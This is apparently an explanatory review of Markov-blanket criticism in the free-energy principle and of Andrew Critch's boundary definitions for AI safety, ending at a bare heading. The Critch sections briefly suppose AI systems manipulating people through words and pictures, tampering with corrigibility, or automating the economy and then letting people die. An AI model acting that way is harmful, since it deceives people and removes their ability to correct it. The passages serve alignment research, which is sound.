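The mathematical criticism began with Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They broke Friston's 2013 argument into six steps and found that three fail. They also showed that the coupling condition and the independence condition don't imply each other, although Friston's papers had used both as definitions of a Markov blanket.

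A blanket can fail even when nothing crosses it directly. Suppose that in the earlier heating example, the weather stays the same for hours, the thermometer takes a fresh reading every minute, and the switch follows the reading from one minute earlier. The weather still affects the switch only through the thermometer. But even if we know the current reading, knowing the weather can help us predict the switch, because the switch depends on the previous reading.

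Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample with one variable of each kind, in which the inside and outside never affect each other directly. Their equations imply a correlation of 0.44 between the two, which falls to 0.15 once we know both blanket variables. If the blanket were exact, it would fall to zero. They also give a system in which the inside and outside affect each other directly but the independence condition still holds.

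Another of their objections applies even when the blanket is exact. In the 2013 version, the internal states encode the belief about the outside, and Biehl and colleagues showed that this belief could be arbitrarily far from the correct one. Later versions use the most likely internal state given the blanket, which depends on the blanket alone. An observer who knew the state of the bacterium's receptors and the system's long-run probabilities could therefore work out its "belief" without looking inside the cell, so it is hard to see why the belief should belong to the inside.

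Friston and colleagues replied that, of these observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that neither condition implies the other, said that the principle applies only where both hold, and admitted that early papers had not made this explicit. They attributed beliefs that miss the correct answer to the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their reply deals with the charge of inconsistency but leaves open how many systems meet both conditions.

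### How few systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues looked for an answer in the simplest systems they could find. Each variable in these systems responds in proportion to the others, the couplings are weak, and random noise acts on everything. They thought that conditions that failed in these systems were unlikely to hold in more complicated ones, such as living systems.

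If we ignore everything but the first-order effects of the couplings, the coupling condition does produce a blanket. At the next level of precision a leak appears, in proportion to

(sensory on external × sensory on internal) + (active on external × active on internal)

where each term is the strength of one direct influence. A blanket state that acts on both sides leaves traces of its past on both, and its present value doesn't account for them. With one variable of each kind and every permitted coupling set to 0.1, the formula leaves a correlation of about 0.005 between inside and outside. The leak disappears if the two products cancel or if each contains a zero. The second happens when influence runs one way around a circle, from external to sensory to internal to active and back.

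But the argument also requires parts of the solenoidal flow to be zero, and the circle doesn't meet that condition. In Aguilera and colleagues' weakly coupled systems, meeting it means that active states can't directly affect external states and sensory states can't directly affect internal ones. The states then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, with equal influence in both directions at each link. Biehl and colleagues had arrived at a similar chain and doubted that "sensory" and "active" still meant much in it. Organisms also seem to depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, such as taking in matter and energy.

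The most damaging result is that a system's average motion can be a poor guide to how its most likely states change. Friston's argument relies on this guide, taking the average over all the occasions when the system's blanket is in a given state. For example, a pendulum at its lowest point is moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, yet it never stops there. To predict which way it will go, we need to know where it came from.

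Aguilera and colleagues found the same problem in their equations. In the symmetrical chain, the average motion is zero to first order, while the most likely external state keeps changing. When they simulated a chain with two external and two internal variables, the path the theory implied drifted like a random walk, but the actual path did not. They got a similar result in a system that had very little noise and only observed its environment. So a system can have a good blanket and still not behave as if it were minimizing free energy.

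Friston and his colleagues had by then weakened their claim, saying that inference appears only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximizes its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next.

### From states to paths

Ramstead and colleagues describe a later version of the principle that deals with whole paths through time instead of states at a moment. In this version, surprisal measures how far a path departs from the expected one. In the long run, the new version approaches the older one.

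The pendulum's path includes its direction, and once we have a full record of the thermometer's readings, knowing the weather adds no information about the switch. More generally, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's entire history if the coupling condition holds, separate noise acts on each kind of state, and only the blanket linked the inside and outside at the start. This closes the gap between the two conditions without assuming a steady state.

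However, a history is an odd sort of edge, because a cell membrane separates a cell from its surroundings now without storing everything that has happened to it. The modeller also needs to know which path to expect. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that the mathematics formalizes the "truism" that systems do, on average, what they do on average.

In *Causal blankets* (2020), Fernando Rosas and colleagues, including Biehl, had already proposed a way to keep only the useful part of the history. They divide a system into an agent and its environment. The sensory variable is the smallest summary of the environment's past that predicts the agent's future as well as the full past does. The active variable summarizes the agent's past in the same way to predict the environment's future. In the heating example, the summary that predicts the switch's next move is just the latest reading. The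 method doesn't require a steady state or a system whose future depends only on its present.

They also proved that every system divided into two parts has a causal blanket, though some divisions give a much more useful description than others. A researcher therefore has to propose the division first, and can't use the method to show that a fox is a thing and the left half of a fox plus a nearby bush is not.

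### Boundaries that have to be rebuilt

The philosopher Kathryn Nave doubts that organisms have lasting blankets. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she argues that the free-energy principle suits stable things, while living things exist only by constantly replacing themselves, including their boundaries. A cell, unlike a rock, has to keep making new membrane, and if its metabolism stops, the boundary eventually breaks down. On this view, the mathematics starts from a fixed set of variables and so leaves out the processes that keep an organism in existence.

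A defender could answer that a blanket doesn't have to follow particular molecules. The voltage across a membrane is still the same variable after every lipid has been replaced. This answer works for a cell that renews itself in place, but less well for one that divides, because one boundary becomes two and no single list of variables fits both before and after the division. Friston's colleagues have since tried to let blankets move and change their members. But a model can follow a boundary without explaining how the organism makes it, and the lack of that explanation was the larger part of Nave's complaint.

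### How much of a blanket is enough

Some defenders of the free energy principle now accept approximate Markov blankets. Raja and colleagues argue that the principle can't cover every interesting system, because some have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds by citing work showing that as systems gain variables, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of them approaches one. These blankets are "soft", and a "blanket index" of zero marks a strict one. If that result holds, near-blankets are everywhere in large systems, which preserves the principle's wide scope but makes having a blanket poor evidence that something is an organism.

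A Markov blanket that leaks some information is good enough for many purposes. In Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, the inside carries about 0.16 bits of information about the outside, but only about 0.02 bits once we know the blanket's state. Such a blanket is enough to support a biologist's claim that nearly all of a cell's interactions with the world go through its membrane. Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary, made with AI safety in mind, also measures leaks in bits.

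The proof that internal states must look as if they infer external ones relies on exact independence. Extending it to leaky blankets would require showing that a small leak causes only a small error in the supposed inference, and the problem with averages would remain even without a leak. Active inference algorithms don't depend on whether these problems can be solved, because their designers assume an agent from the start. Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms don't affect this approach.

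## Critch's definition of a boundary for AI safety

Andrew Critch divided organisms from their surroundings in much the same way as Friston, but for a different purpose. Between July and December 2022 he published four LessWrong posts about boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. The index page, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, sets out a plan that starts from a gap in game theory and ends with risks to human existence. The October post, Critch (2022), *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, contains the mathematics.

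### Eight problems and a missing concept

Critch lists eight alignment problems that he thinks a better definition of a boundary would help with. Containment means confining an AI to a "box" from which it can affect the world only through approved channels. Corrigibility means building an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Mild optimization is an attempt to stop an AI from pursuing a task further than anyone wanted, and impact regularization is an attempt to stop it from causing side effects. The other four problems concern trained models that pursue goals of their own, AIs that judge actions only by their consequences, human preferences that change over time, and how to define what would have happened if an AI had chosen differently.

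Several of these problems are easy to restate in terms of boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch's account of corrigibility, in which the AI respects a boundary around people's ability to decide whether to correct it. The AI would violate that boundary by tampering with their perceptions, actions or thoughts. Critch also wrote that researchers could often make "minimizing side effects" more specific by treating it as respect for boundaries.

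Critch's larger aim was to make boundaries more fundamental than preferences. An AI that is supposed to do what people want must first find out what they want, which is a large part of the alignment problem. If a boundary depends only on which parts of the world influence which others, an AI might be able to find it by measurement.

### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. He splits each state, which describes the whole world, into four parts: the environment E, the viscera V (the interior of the living system), and a boundary made of a passive part P and an active part A. The environment mainly controls P, which carries perceptions, and the viscera mainly control A, which carries actions. For a rabbit, E includes a fox, P the eyes and ears, A the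 muscles and V the brain. The parts must cover everything without overlapping, but they need not be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, four direct influences are missing between one time step and the next. The environment does not directly affect the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera do not directly affect the environment or the passive boundary. The fox can therefore affect the rabbit's brain only through passive parts such as its eyes, and the brain can affect the fox only through active parts such as its muscles. Critch calls this an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and he measures the leaks as follows:

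Infiltration = Agg over t of I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X when we already know Z. "Agg" combines the values from all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much the environment helps us predict an organism's next interior state and action when we already know everything about the organism now. Exfiltration is how much the interior helps us predict what happens outside it when we already know the boundary and the environment.

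Suppose the interior is a single bit. At each step it keeps its value with probability 0.9, and otherwise it directly copies an environment bit, which is a fresh flip of a fair coin. If the environment bit matches the interior, the interior can't change. If they differ, the interior changes with probability 0.1. Someone who can't see the environment therefore gives a change a probability of 0.05. Our uncertainty about an event with probability p is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so

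Infiltration = h(0.05) − [½ h(0) + ½ h(0.1)] = 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits per step

Every step is alike, so the average and the maximum are the same. Exfiltration is zero because the interior never affects the environment.

If the environment bit reached the interior through the passive boundary instead, infiltration would be zero, because we would already know P. It would still be zero if the interior copied P at every step and had no influence on its own state. Infiltration therefore measures influence that bypasses the senses and misses control exercised through them. This is a serious gap for AI safety, since a persuasive AI could manipulate people using only words and pictures. Critch counts tampering with perceptions as a violation, but low infiltration does not rule it out. A commenter on Lakin (2023), *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simplified account of Critch's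 definition, similarly wrote that knowing an attack can come only through the expected channels "doesn't help very much".

The two measures can also miss a connection between inside and outside. Suppose a new coin flip sets both V and E at each step. V and E always match, yet infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, because the present value of one doesn't help predict the next value of the other. Critch's causal diagram excludes this kind of shared noise, but an AI that measured only infiltration and exfiltration would not detect it.

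### Decisions that keep the boundary in place

Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. He defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present V, A and P, but not the environment, and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule might maximize expected utility, but Critch thinks it is more realistic to use a satisficing rule, which accepts any option that is good enough.

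A description error measures how badly a rule predicts what the system does, not how well the system decides. Critch's first example is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. In the one-bit example, the best rule gives the interior a 0.95 chance of staying the same, and its error is 0.052 bits, which equals the infiltration. With this measure, no rule can have a smaller error than the infiltration at that step, because no rule can use the environment. Critch states the zero-error case, in which a perfect rule implies no infiltration. A rule that gave a 0.99 chance of staying the same would have an error of about 0.11 bits, of which 0.052 would come from the infiltration and the rest from the rule being wrong.

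A rule can fit over a long period only if the boundary stays fairly intact and the system's choices don't make the rule false. A rabbit that hops up to a fox will soon be eaten, and the rule that described its behavior will no longer fit. The definition is deliberately circular, since the system perpetuates its own way of making decisions. Critch expects such systems to be common because they last longer than others, which he calls "survival of the survivalists". He also defines a "situation rule", which predicts P and E without using V. If this rule keeps working, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to have a niche.

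However, the requirement excludes less than it seems to, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule. A rock, for example, fits the rule "stay as you are" for centuries. Critch means to define living systems, though he avoids the word "agent" because many of them are not very agentic. An AI that used his definition to decide what to protect would need a further test to leave out rocks.

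### How close this is to Friston's division

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) leaves out the same four influences, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) writes the same omissions into its equations of motion. Critch found the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston only after finishing his second draft, and noticed that its diagram was "nearly identical" to his own.

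| | Critch | Friston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside | Viscera, environment | Internal states, external states |
| Boundary | Active and passive | Active and sensory |
| Time | Separate steps | Continuous |
| Test of separation | The far side doesn't help predict the next step | Inside and outside are independent given the blanket, at steady state or over whole paths |
| Leaks | Measured in bits | Zero by definition |
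| What the inside does | Follows a decision rule that keeps the boundary going | Looks as if it infers what is outside |

Friston's test of separation requires independence at steady state. The absence of direct influence between two parts of a system does not guarantee this independence. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) works out when it does guarantee independence for systems whose long-run probabilities follow a bell curve, but leaves open whether realistic models meet those conditions. Critch's definition doesn't depend on the answer, because it needs no steady state and concerns only the next time step.

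It also guarantees less, because the outside can still help predict the inside when we know only the boundary's present state, as in the earlier heating example with the delayed switch. The two are independent only given the boundary's whole history and the starting conditions. The path version of Friston's principle has the same requirement, so that version and Critch's definition are nearly the same. The main remaining difference is that Friston and colleagues explicitly require independent noise on each part, whereas Critch's diagram only implies it.

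Both definitions draw on Judea Pearl's work, so their similarity is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it first appears. Critch had also read some of Friston's work, but found it "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he built his own mathematics from Pearl's causal diagrams.

Critch borrowed Pearl's diagrams and his idea that some variables can screen off others. He added the time steps, the separation of A from P, the measures of leakage and the decision rule. The resulting boundary is not a Markov blanket in Pearl's original sense, because in Critch's diagram the Pearl blanket of V at one time step includes V at the previous and next steps, as well as parts of the boundary at all three steps.

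The objection that Bruineberg and colleagues raised against Friston therefore applies to Critch too. Pearl's method takes a set of variables as given, whereas Critch wants to find the real edge of an organism. An AI could use his definition to score a proposed split of the world, but not to choose which splits to try. Lakin suggests that an AI could use causal discovery, a family of methods that infer causal diagrams from data, but gives no example of this working on people.

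### Three objections to minimizing free energy

Critch thinks the textbook makes a "crucial mistake" by treating organisms as minimizers of free energy. He gives three reasons, each in a sentence.

One is that many organisms are better described as satisficers than as optimizers. A rabbit that needs a burrow may take the first dry one it finds. An active inference researcher could partly reproduce this by giving every dry burrow the same prior preference. But a planner that minimizes expected free energy still has to compare its options, and it might send the rabbit to inspect another burrow because minimizing expected free energy also favors plans that resolve uncertainty. The objection is reasonable against active inference as an account of how animals plan, though Critch cites no evidence about animals. It is weaker against the free-energy principle, in which minimization is a tendency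 that noise constantly disturbs, so nothing has to reach the best possible state.

The next reason is that minimizing "energy" leaves out collective bargaining, which lets organisms conserve energy and use it for other goals. Critch links this to "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for competition that forces everyone to give up things they value. For instance, trees in a forest grow tall to escape each other's shade. If they could all agree to stay short, they would get the same light and save the sugar they use to grow tall trunks.

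As written, this seems to confuse physical energy, which sugar stores, with variational free energy, which is a score for beliefs. Friston and colleagues say that variational free energy is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. A rabbit that runs from a fox may lower its variational free energy while burning a lot of sugar. Minimizing variational free energy does not require an animal to save physical energy, and it does not stop the animal from using any physical energy it saves for other things.

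A better version of the objection would be that a theory of one organism minimizing its own score leaves out agreements that benefit several organisms. A theory in which each organism maximizes its own utility also leaves them out. Critch may well accept that, since the first post in his series was about a concept he thinks utility theory lacks. The gap is then common to theories of individual choice and is no reason to prefer another of them over active inference.

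Critch's last reason is that organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, rather than because they minimize surprise to their world models. The two views are closer than this contrast suggests, since on both accounts an organism acts to keep itself going. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston define surprise by how far an organism's observations are from the ones it prefers, which are those that preserve its integrity. A fish, for example, prefers to observe that it is in water. They also describe maintaining a Markov blanket as central to how living things sustain themselves.

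Active inference and Critch's definition can still disagree about what has to continue for something to survive. Suppose someone keeps a rabbit sedated in an incubator. Its temperature and heart rate stay normal, so those observations are unsurprising. But the rule that described the rabbit's behaviour before the drug no longer predicts what it does, so by Critch's standard it has not survived as the decision-maker it was. An active inference researcher could reach the same verdict by including ordinary rabbit behaviour among the preferred observations, but would have to choose to include it. This matters for AI safety because an AI could keep people healthy while making all their decisions for them.

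Critch concludes that active inference isn't quite right "for capturing respect for boundaries as a moral precept". That is a fair reason for him not to use it, but the textbook presents active inference as an explanation of behaviour, and his objection isn't evidence against that explanation.

### When a crossing is not a violation

Organisms sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If Alex's actions let Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

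Lakin drops this distinction by defining a violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, so an operation would be a violation even if the patient had asked for it. Critch's version is more sensible but harder to state mathematically. Bailey's rule can cover the decision to open up, but it can't take Alex's DNA as an input while the DNA is still part of the environment. If the DNA passes directly into the interior, the rule becomes less accurate just when Critch says Alex is respecting it. Counting the opening as part of the passive boundary would remove the infiltration, but we could do the same for a wound, so we would still need a way to tell a chosen opening from a forced one.

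Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries is a natural norm. He expects colonies of fairly arbitrary living systems to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. He reasons that mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, so creatures with very different preferences could agree on rules stated in those terms. He calls this speculation, although he thinks "there's a theorem here". His human example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

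The example is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the people who wrote the Belmont Report already valued autonomy. The measures are also less neutral than Critch suggests, because two observers will get different numbers of bits if they divide the world differently or assign different probabilities to its histories. The conjecture concerns interactions from which both sides can gain. Foxes gain by eating rabbits, and living together for a long time has not led them to respect the boundary of a rabbit's skin. The case that worries alignment theorists is closer to that of foxes and rabbits, because a powerful AI might gain more by crossing human boundaries than by respecting them.

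Even a shared norm of this kind would not cover some serious harms. A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes»* compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone would die, even though the AI would have crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but Critch's definition doesn't mention promises. The alignment researcher davidad has nonetheless included respect for boundaries in a proposed safety specification for AI.

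### Boundaries and Cartesian frames

The closest earlier work on the alignment side is Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of act and state. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. The frame can be drawn as a table, with her acts (the two roads) as rows and the environment states (the weather) as columns.

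Critch says his definition closely resembles a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into viscera and boundary. The division matters because an agent in a Cartesian frame has no interior, so nothing can leak into it or damage its ability to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the agent can choose freely, whereas Critch wants to measure how freely a particular creature can choose and whether that will last. A Cartesian frame also needs no probabilities, so it doesn't measure anything in bits.

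In his reply to Critch, *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant separates two ways of dividing the world. We can sort its objects into those inside an agent and those outside, or, more generally, we can divide its possible states into independent features. For two coins, "the first coin is heads" and "the coins match" together determine the whole state, but the second feature does not belong to either coin. Garrabrant wants this generality for things such as memes and algorithms, which have no fixed location. Critch answered that his boundaries were never only physical and include social ones, and Garrabrant agreed about the terminology. Garrabrant also says that preventing leakage inward, where outside features control the inside, protects the agent's free will, and that preventing information from leaking outward protects its privacy.

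In a comment on Critch's October post, Garrabrant called it his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year. He already knew it was a mistake to treat the separation of inside from outside as symmetrical, but he said the post showed him how important that mistake was. He doubted, though, that every part of a boundary is either active or passive, since the viscera and the environment may both control a part, or neither may. Critch proposed classifying each feature as active or passive using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Garrabrant thought this might define a division without producing natural categories. He also objected to describing a boundary as a set of physical nodes that persists through linear time, a difficulty that is easiest to see in an animal that moves. He said he mostly didn't know how to build the model he wanted instead.

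## Agents that move: can a Markov blanket follow them?

Garrabrant's difficulty with boundaries that persist through time is worst for a creature whose path depends on what it senses. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the alignment theorist Abram Demski argued that theories that use Markov blankets to mark off agents are "doomed" for this reason. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Demski thought Bruineberg and colleagues had already dealt with Friston's use of blankets, and he aimed his post mainly at Critch.

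### Two cells and a rabbit

The argument starts from a model in which each node describes one small region of space at one moment. Suppose a rabbit sits between two cells of grass. If it hears a rustle on one side, it steps to the other, and a rustle is equally likely on either side. A modeller who wants to mark off the rabbit one moment later can choose from four sets of nodes.

| Nodes inside the boundary | Rabbit steps left | Rabbit steps right |
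|---|---|---|
| Neither cell | Rabbit left out | Rabbit left out |
| Left cell | Rabbit only | Grass only |
| Right cell | Grass only | Rabbit only |
| Both cells | Rabbit and grass | Rabbit and grass |

None of the four sets contains the rabbit and only the rabbit in both cases. The problem grows with every move. If the rabbit makes ten such moves along a row of cells, it can take 1,024 paths. A set that covers all of them needs 65 nodes, of which the rabbit occupies only ten on any one path.

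Finding out which way the rabbit went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities in a model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once we know every value, no variable can give us more information about another, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. The argument doesn't apply to things that stay still or move predictably, such as a train that keeps to its timetable. But almost everything we would call an agent sometimes changes direction because of what it senses.

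Demski considered one possible solution, in which a modeller uses a single node for the rabbit at each moment, wherever it is, or one node for each of its neurons. But anyone who can draw that model has already picked out the rabbit and doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

### Blankets that are not places

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, replied in the comments on Demski's post that the argument applies only to what he called structural Markov blankets, which are fixed sets of nodes that cut a causal graph in two. In general, he wrote, a blanket can be any random variable that, once we know its value, makes two groups of variables independent of each other. We might calculate such a variable from different nodes on different occasions.

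For example, suppose each cell is independently sunny or shady with equal probability. If the rabbit's cell is sunny, its skin is warm and its heart beats fast with probability 0.9. If the cell is shady, its skin is cool and the probability is 0.1. Once we know that the rabbit's skin is warm, the probability of a fast heartbeat is 0.9, and learning about either cell or the signal doesn't change it. Skin temperature is therefore a blanket between the heart and the weather. The left cell is not a blanket, because if we know only that it is sunny, the probability still depends on the right cell, and is 0.9 if that cell is sunny and 0.5 if it is shady. A fixed set of nodes could be a blanket only if it included both cells and the signal, most of which are outside the rabbit.

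Demski accepted the point. He first marked the whole post "no longer endorsed", and later replaced this with a narrower note in which he said he had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. So Eisenstat's argument still holds for structural blankets, but not for Markov blankets in general.

Wentworth had expected more objections and raised one himself. He reasoned that if we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that a person can know that the temperature and lighting of a rabbit's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

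Demski is right that the variable makes sense before anyone has located the rabbit. But calculating it from the cells requires a rule that picks out rabbit skin in every possible state of the world, and such a rule is a rabbit detector. Wentworth's worry is more serious for an AI that has to find people in raw physical data.

The general notion of a blanket also carries less causal information. In a causal graph, the arrows show which parts of a boundary carry influence inward, like a rabbit's ears, and which carry it outward, like its legs. Conditional independence is symmetrical, so it can't distinguish the two. It is also unclear what changing the blanket would mean, because heating the left cell warms the rabbit's skin only if the rabbit is there. Demski guessed that causal properties would be among the hardest to recover, and he thought Critch needed them to talk about inputs and outputs.

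One commenter proposed restoring cause and effect with a second, high-level causal model whose variables include skin temperature. A map would match each intervention in one model to an intervention in the other, so "warm the skin" would mean "heat whichever cell holds the rabbit". Someone would still have to supply the map.

### Whether the argument touches Critch

Another commenter denied that Critch's definition has this problem. Critch calculates the boundary from the state of the world, so it can change as the world does. The calculation might return a list of zeros and ones showing which regions make up the boundary at that moment. Critch's longer name for the concept in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes the word "dynamic".

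Demski replied that Critch's boundary is not really a Markov blanket, because Critch wants an approximate barrier to information rather than exact independence. He added that if the boundary can consist of different variables in different states of the world, someone has to say what conditional independence means in that case. He suspected that a good answer would amount to Wentworth's proposal.

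That seems right, and it means the definition still works. We can calculate infiltration for any random variables, including ones that follow a moving rabbit. But the function that picks out the boundary, which Critch does not specify, would also have to track the rabbit's position.

### Labels that change over time

Active inference researchers ran into the same problem with flames. As a flame burns along a fuse, the material in it constantly changes, so no fixed set of particles is the flame. The philosopher Andy Clark had argued in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that in living things the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". But most work on the free-energy principle still assumed a blanket that the modeller had specified in advance.

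In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) offer an algorithm for finding blankets that move. They argue that the usual requirement of a fixed blanket is too strict, because it excludes the flame, and too loose, because it lets any stretch of the fuse count as a thing. Allowing blankets to move makes the second problem much worse by adding an enormous number of candidates. They therefore add a rule from outside the free-energy principle, which is to prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

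The algorithm summarizes the system with three groups of hidden variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior of the object. As in Friston's division, s and z can affect each other only through b. Every small piece of the system, such as a point on the fuse, also has a label, ω, that says which group it currently belongs to. The label determines which hidden variables explain the measurement y taken at that piece. For a piece labelled "interior",

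p(y | ω = interior, s, b, z) = p(y | ω = interior, z)

A piece's label can change from one moment to the next, but a piece of the environment has to become part of the boundary before it can become part of the interior.

To fit the model, the algorithm estimates the hidden variables from the current labels, re-estimates the labels from the hidden variables, adjusts the model's other parameters, and repeats. Its score is the evidence lower bound, or negative free energy, which penalizes needless complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran each test at least ten times and kept the run with the best score.

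In the two-cell example, the left cell would sometimes be interior and sometimes environment, so the modeller would not have to choose a fixed set of nodes. The boundary variables in b are a blanket in Wentworth's general sense. They also keep some of the causal structure that he gave up in his reply, because the model restricts what can affect what at the next step. But Beck and Ramstead build that restriction into the model. The algorithm looks for the best labels on the assumption that there is a blanket, so its answer is not evidence that the system has a blanket.

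### Four tests, from a toy to a simulated cell

The first test used Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method that looks for fixed blankets finds one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls move. The new algorithm most often labels the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they are on, and the still balls as the environment. The boundary consists of balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision, so it is empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the still balls are the boundary, and a swinging ball is the object when it is on one side and the environment when it is on the other.

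The burning fuse example is closest to Eisenstat's case. Beck and Ramstead varied the supply of fuel and oxidizer, which changes how fast the flame travels, so no fixed set of places and times contains the flame and nothing else. They trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When one flame went out, its label disappeared. Some runs produced odder labels, such as marking the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

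Surprisingly, the environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than the interior's did, and the interior's mostly tracked the heat released. This fits poorly with the idea that a thing's internal states model its surroundings.

The third test used the Lorenz attractor, a system in which a single point loops chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled the point as object near one centre, environment near the other, and boundary in between. The last test used a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel each other. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five, but two were stages of the membrane (simple and complex), two were stages of the nucleus (disordered and tight), and one was the initial disorder. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

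Beck and Ramstead mostly judge the labels by whether they look sensible, and by that standard the results for the cradle and the fuse are impressive. But in the Lorenz system the "object" is a phase of one point's motion, and the algorithm labels the cell's membrane as a new object when it changes shape. An algorithm meant to protect a particular person would need to recognize the same person after such a change. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats the dynamics as linear and lets the labels change independently of what the object is doing.

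They claim only that good labels help an observer predict and summarize, not that the labels reveal the real boundaries of things. This is one of the two options that Bruineberg and colleagues offered. They also define an object's type by how its boundary behaves in a given environment, regardless of what is inside. That definition suits a physicist but is less useful to an alignment theorist, who worries about two AIs that behave identically during testing and differently afterwards.

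### Searching data for agents

The alignment side has made its own attempts. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, describes a program that takes unlabelled recordings of many variables and tries to find the agents among them. It discards inactive variables and sorts the rest into clusters that share a lot of information. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket:

P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) P(E′ | I, S, A)

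Here I, E, S and A are the cluster's internal, external, sensory and active variables, and a prime marks the next time step. The two sides may differ by a small amount of information, ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters.

Zarncke ran the program on simulated agents, each a simple controller in a shared environment. When the agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. This follows from the test, because two robots that share a charger are not independent. One robot's next charge helps predict the other's. The program also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels in different places that all respond to the same sunlight. It often put variables that rarely changed in the wrong category, so Zarncke altered the simulated agents to avoid this. The post gives no accuracy figures and says the method doesn't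 yet find agents in real-world data.

Merging agents that interact is a serious failure, because interactions between agents are much of what Zarncke wants to study. The Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page describes a 2026 project to develop the method, partly so that regulators can detect agents without relying on designers' claims. A looser ε might keep interacting agents separate, but it would also accept clusters with poor boundaries.

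The program as written doesn't handle movement either, because it sorts each variable once for the whole recording. In the two-cell example, it would fail just as Eisenstat predicts. Zarncke recognizes that a fixed set of raw measurements can't follow a moving agent, and suggests first finding quantities that stay the same as the agent moves.

An unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes finding the right scale before looking for agents. It chooses the scale using effective information, the number of bits a system's present state carries about its next state when all present states are equally likely. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three it moves to one of those three at random, and the fourth never changes. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we treat the first three states as one,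 effective information rises to 1 bit, because each of the two remaining states leads only to itself. The draft recommends finding the grouping with the highest effective information, then looking for tightly connected clusters at that scale and treating them as agents.

Grouping states in this way could in principle handle movement. Each state describes the whole system, so "hungry rabbit on the left" and "hungry rabbit on the right" could go into one group. But the draft contains no experiments, and its argument that natural selection makes the best grouping coincide with Markov blankets is only informal.

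None of these methods separates agents from other things with boundaries. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm treats a flame just as it would a rabbit. DeepMind (2022) instead defined agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. If running left now led to the fox, a rabbit that learned of the change would start running right, while a flame would carry on towards the fuel. Zarncke considers such experiments promising but left them out of the project. These experiments complement blanket detection more than they replace it, because an experimenter needs to know which variables might be an agent's actions before changing their effects.

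### Who cites whom

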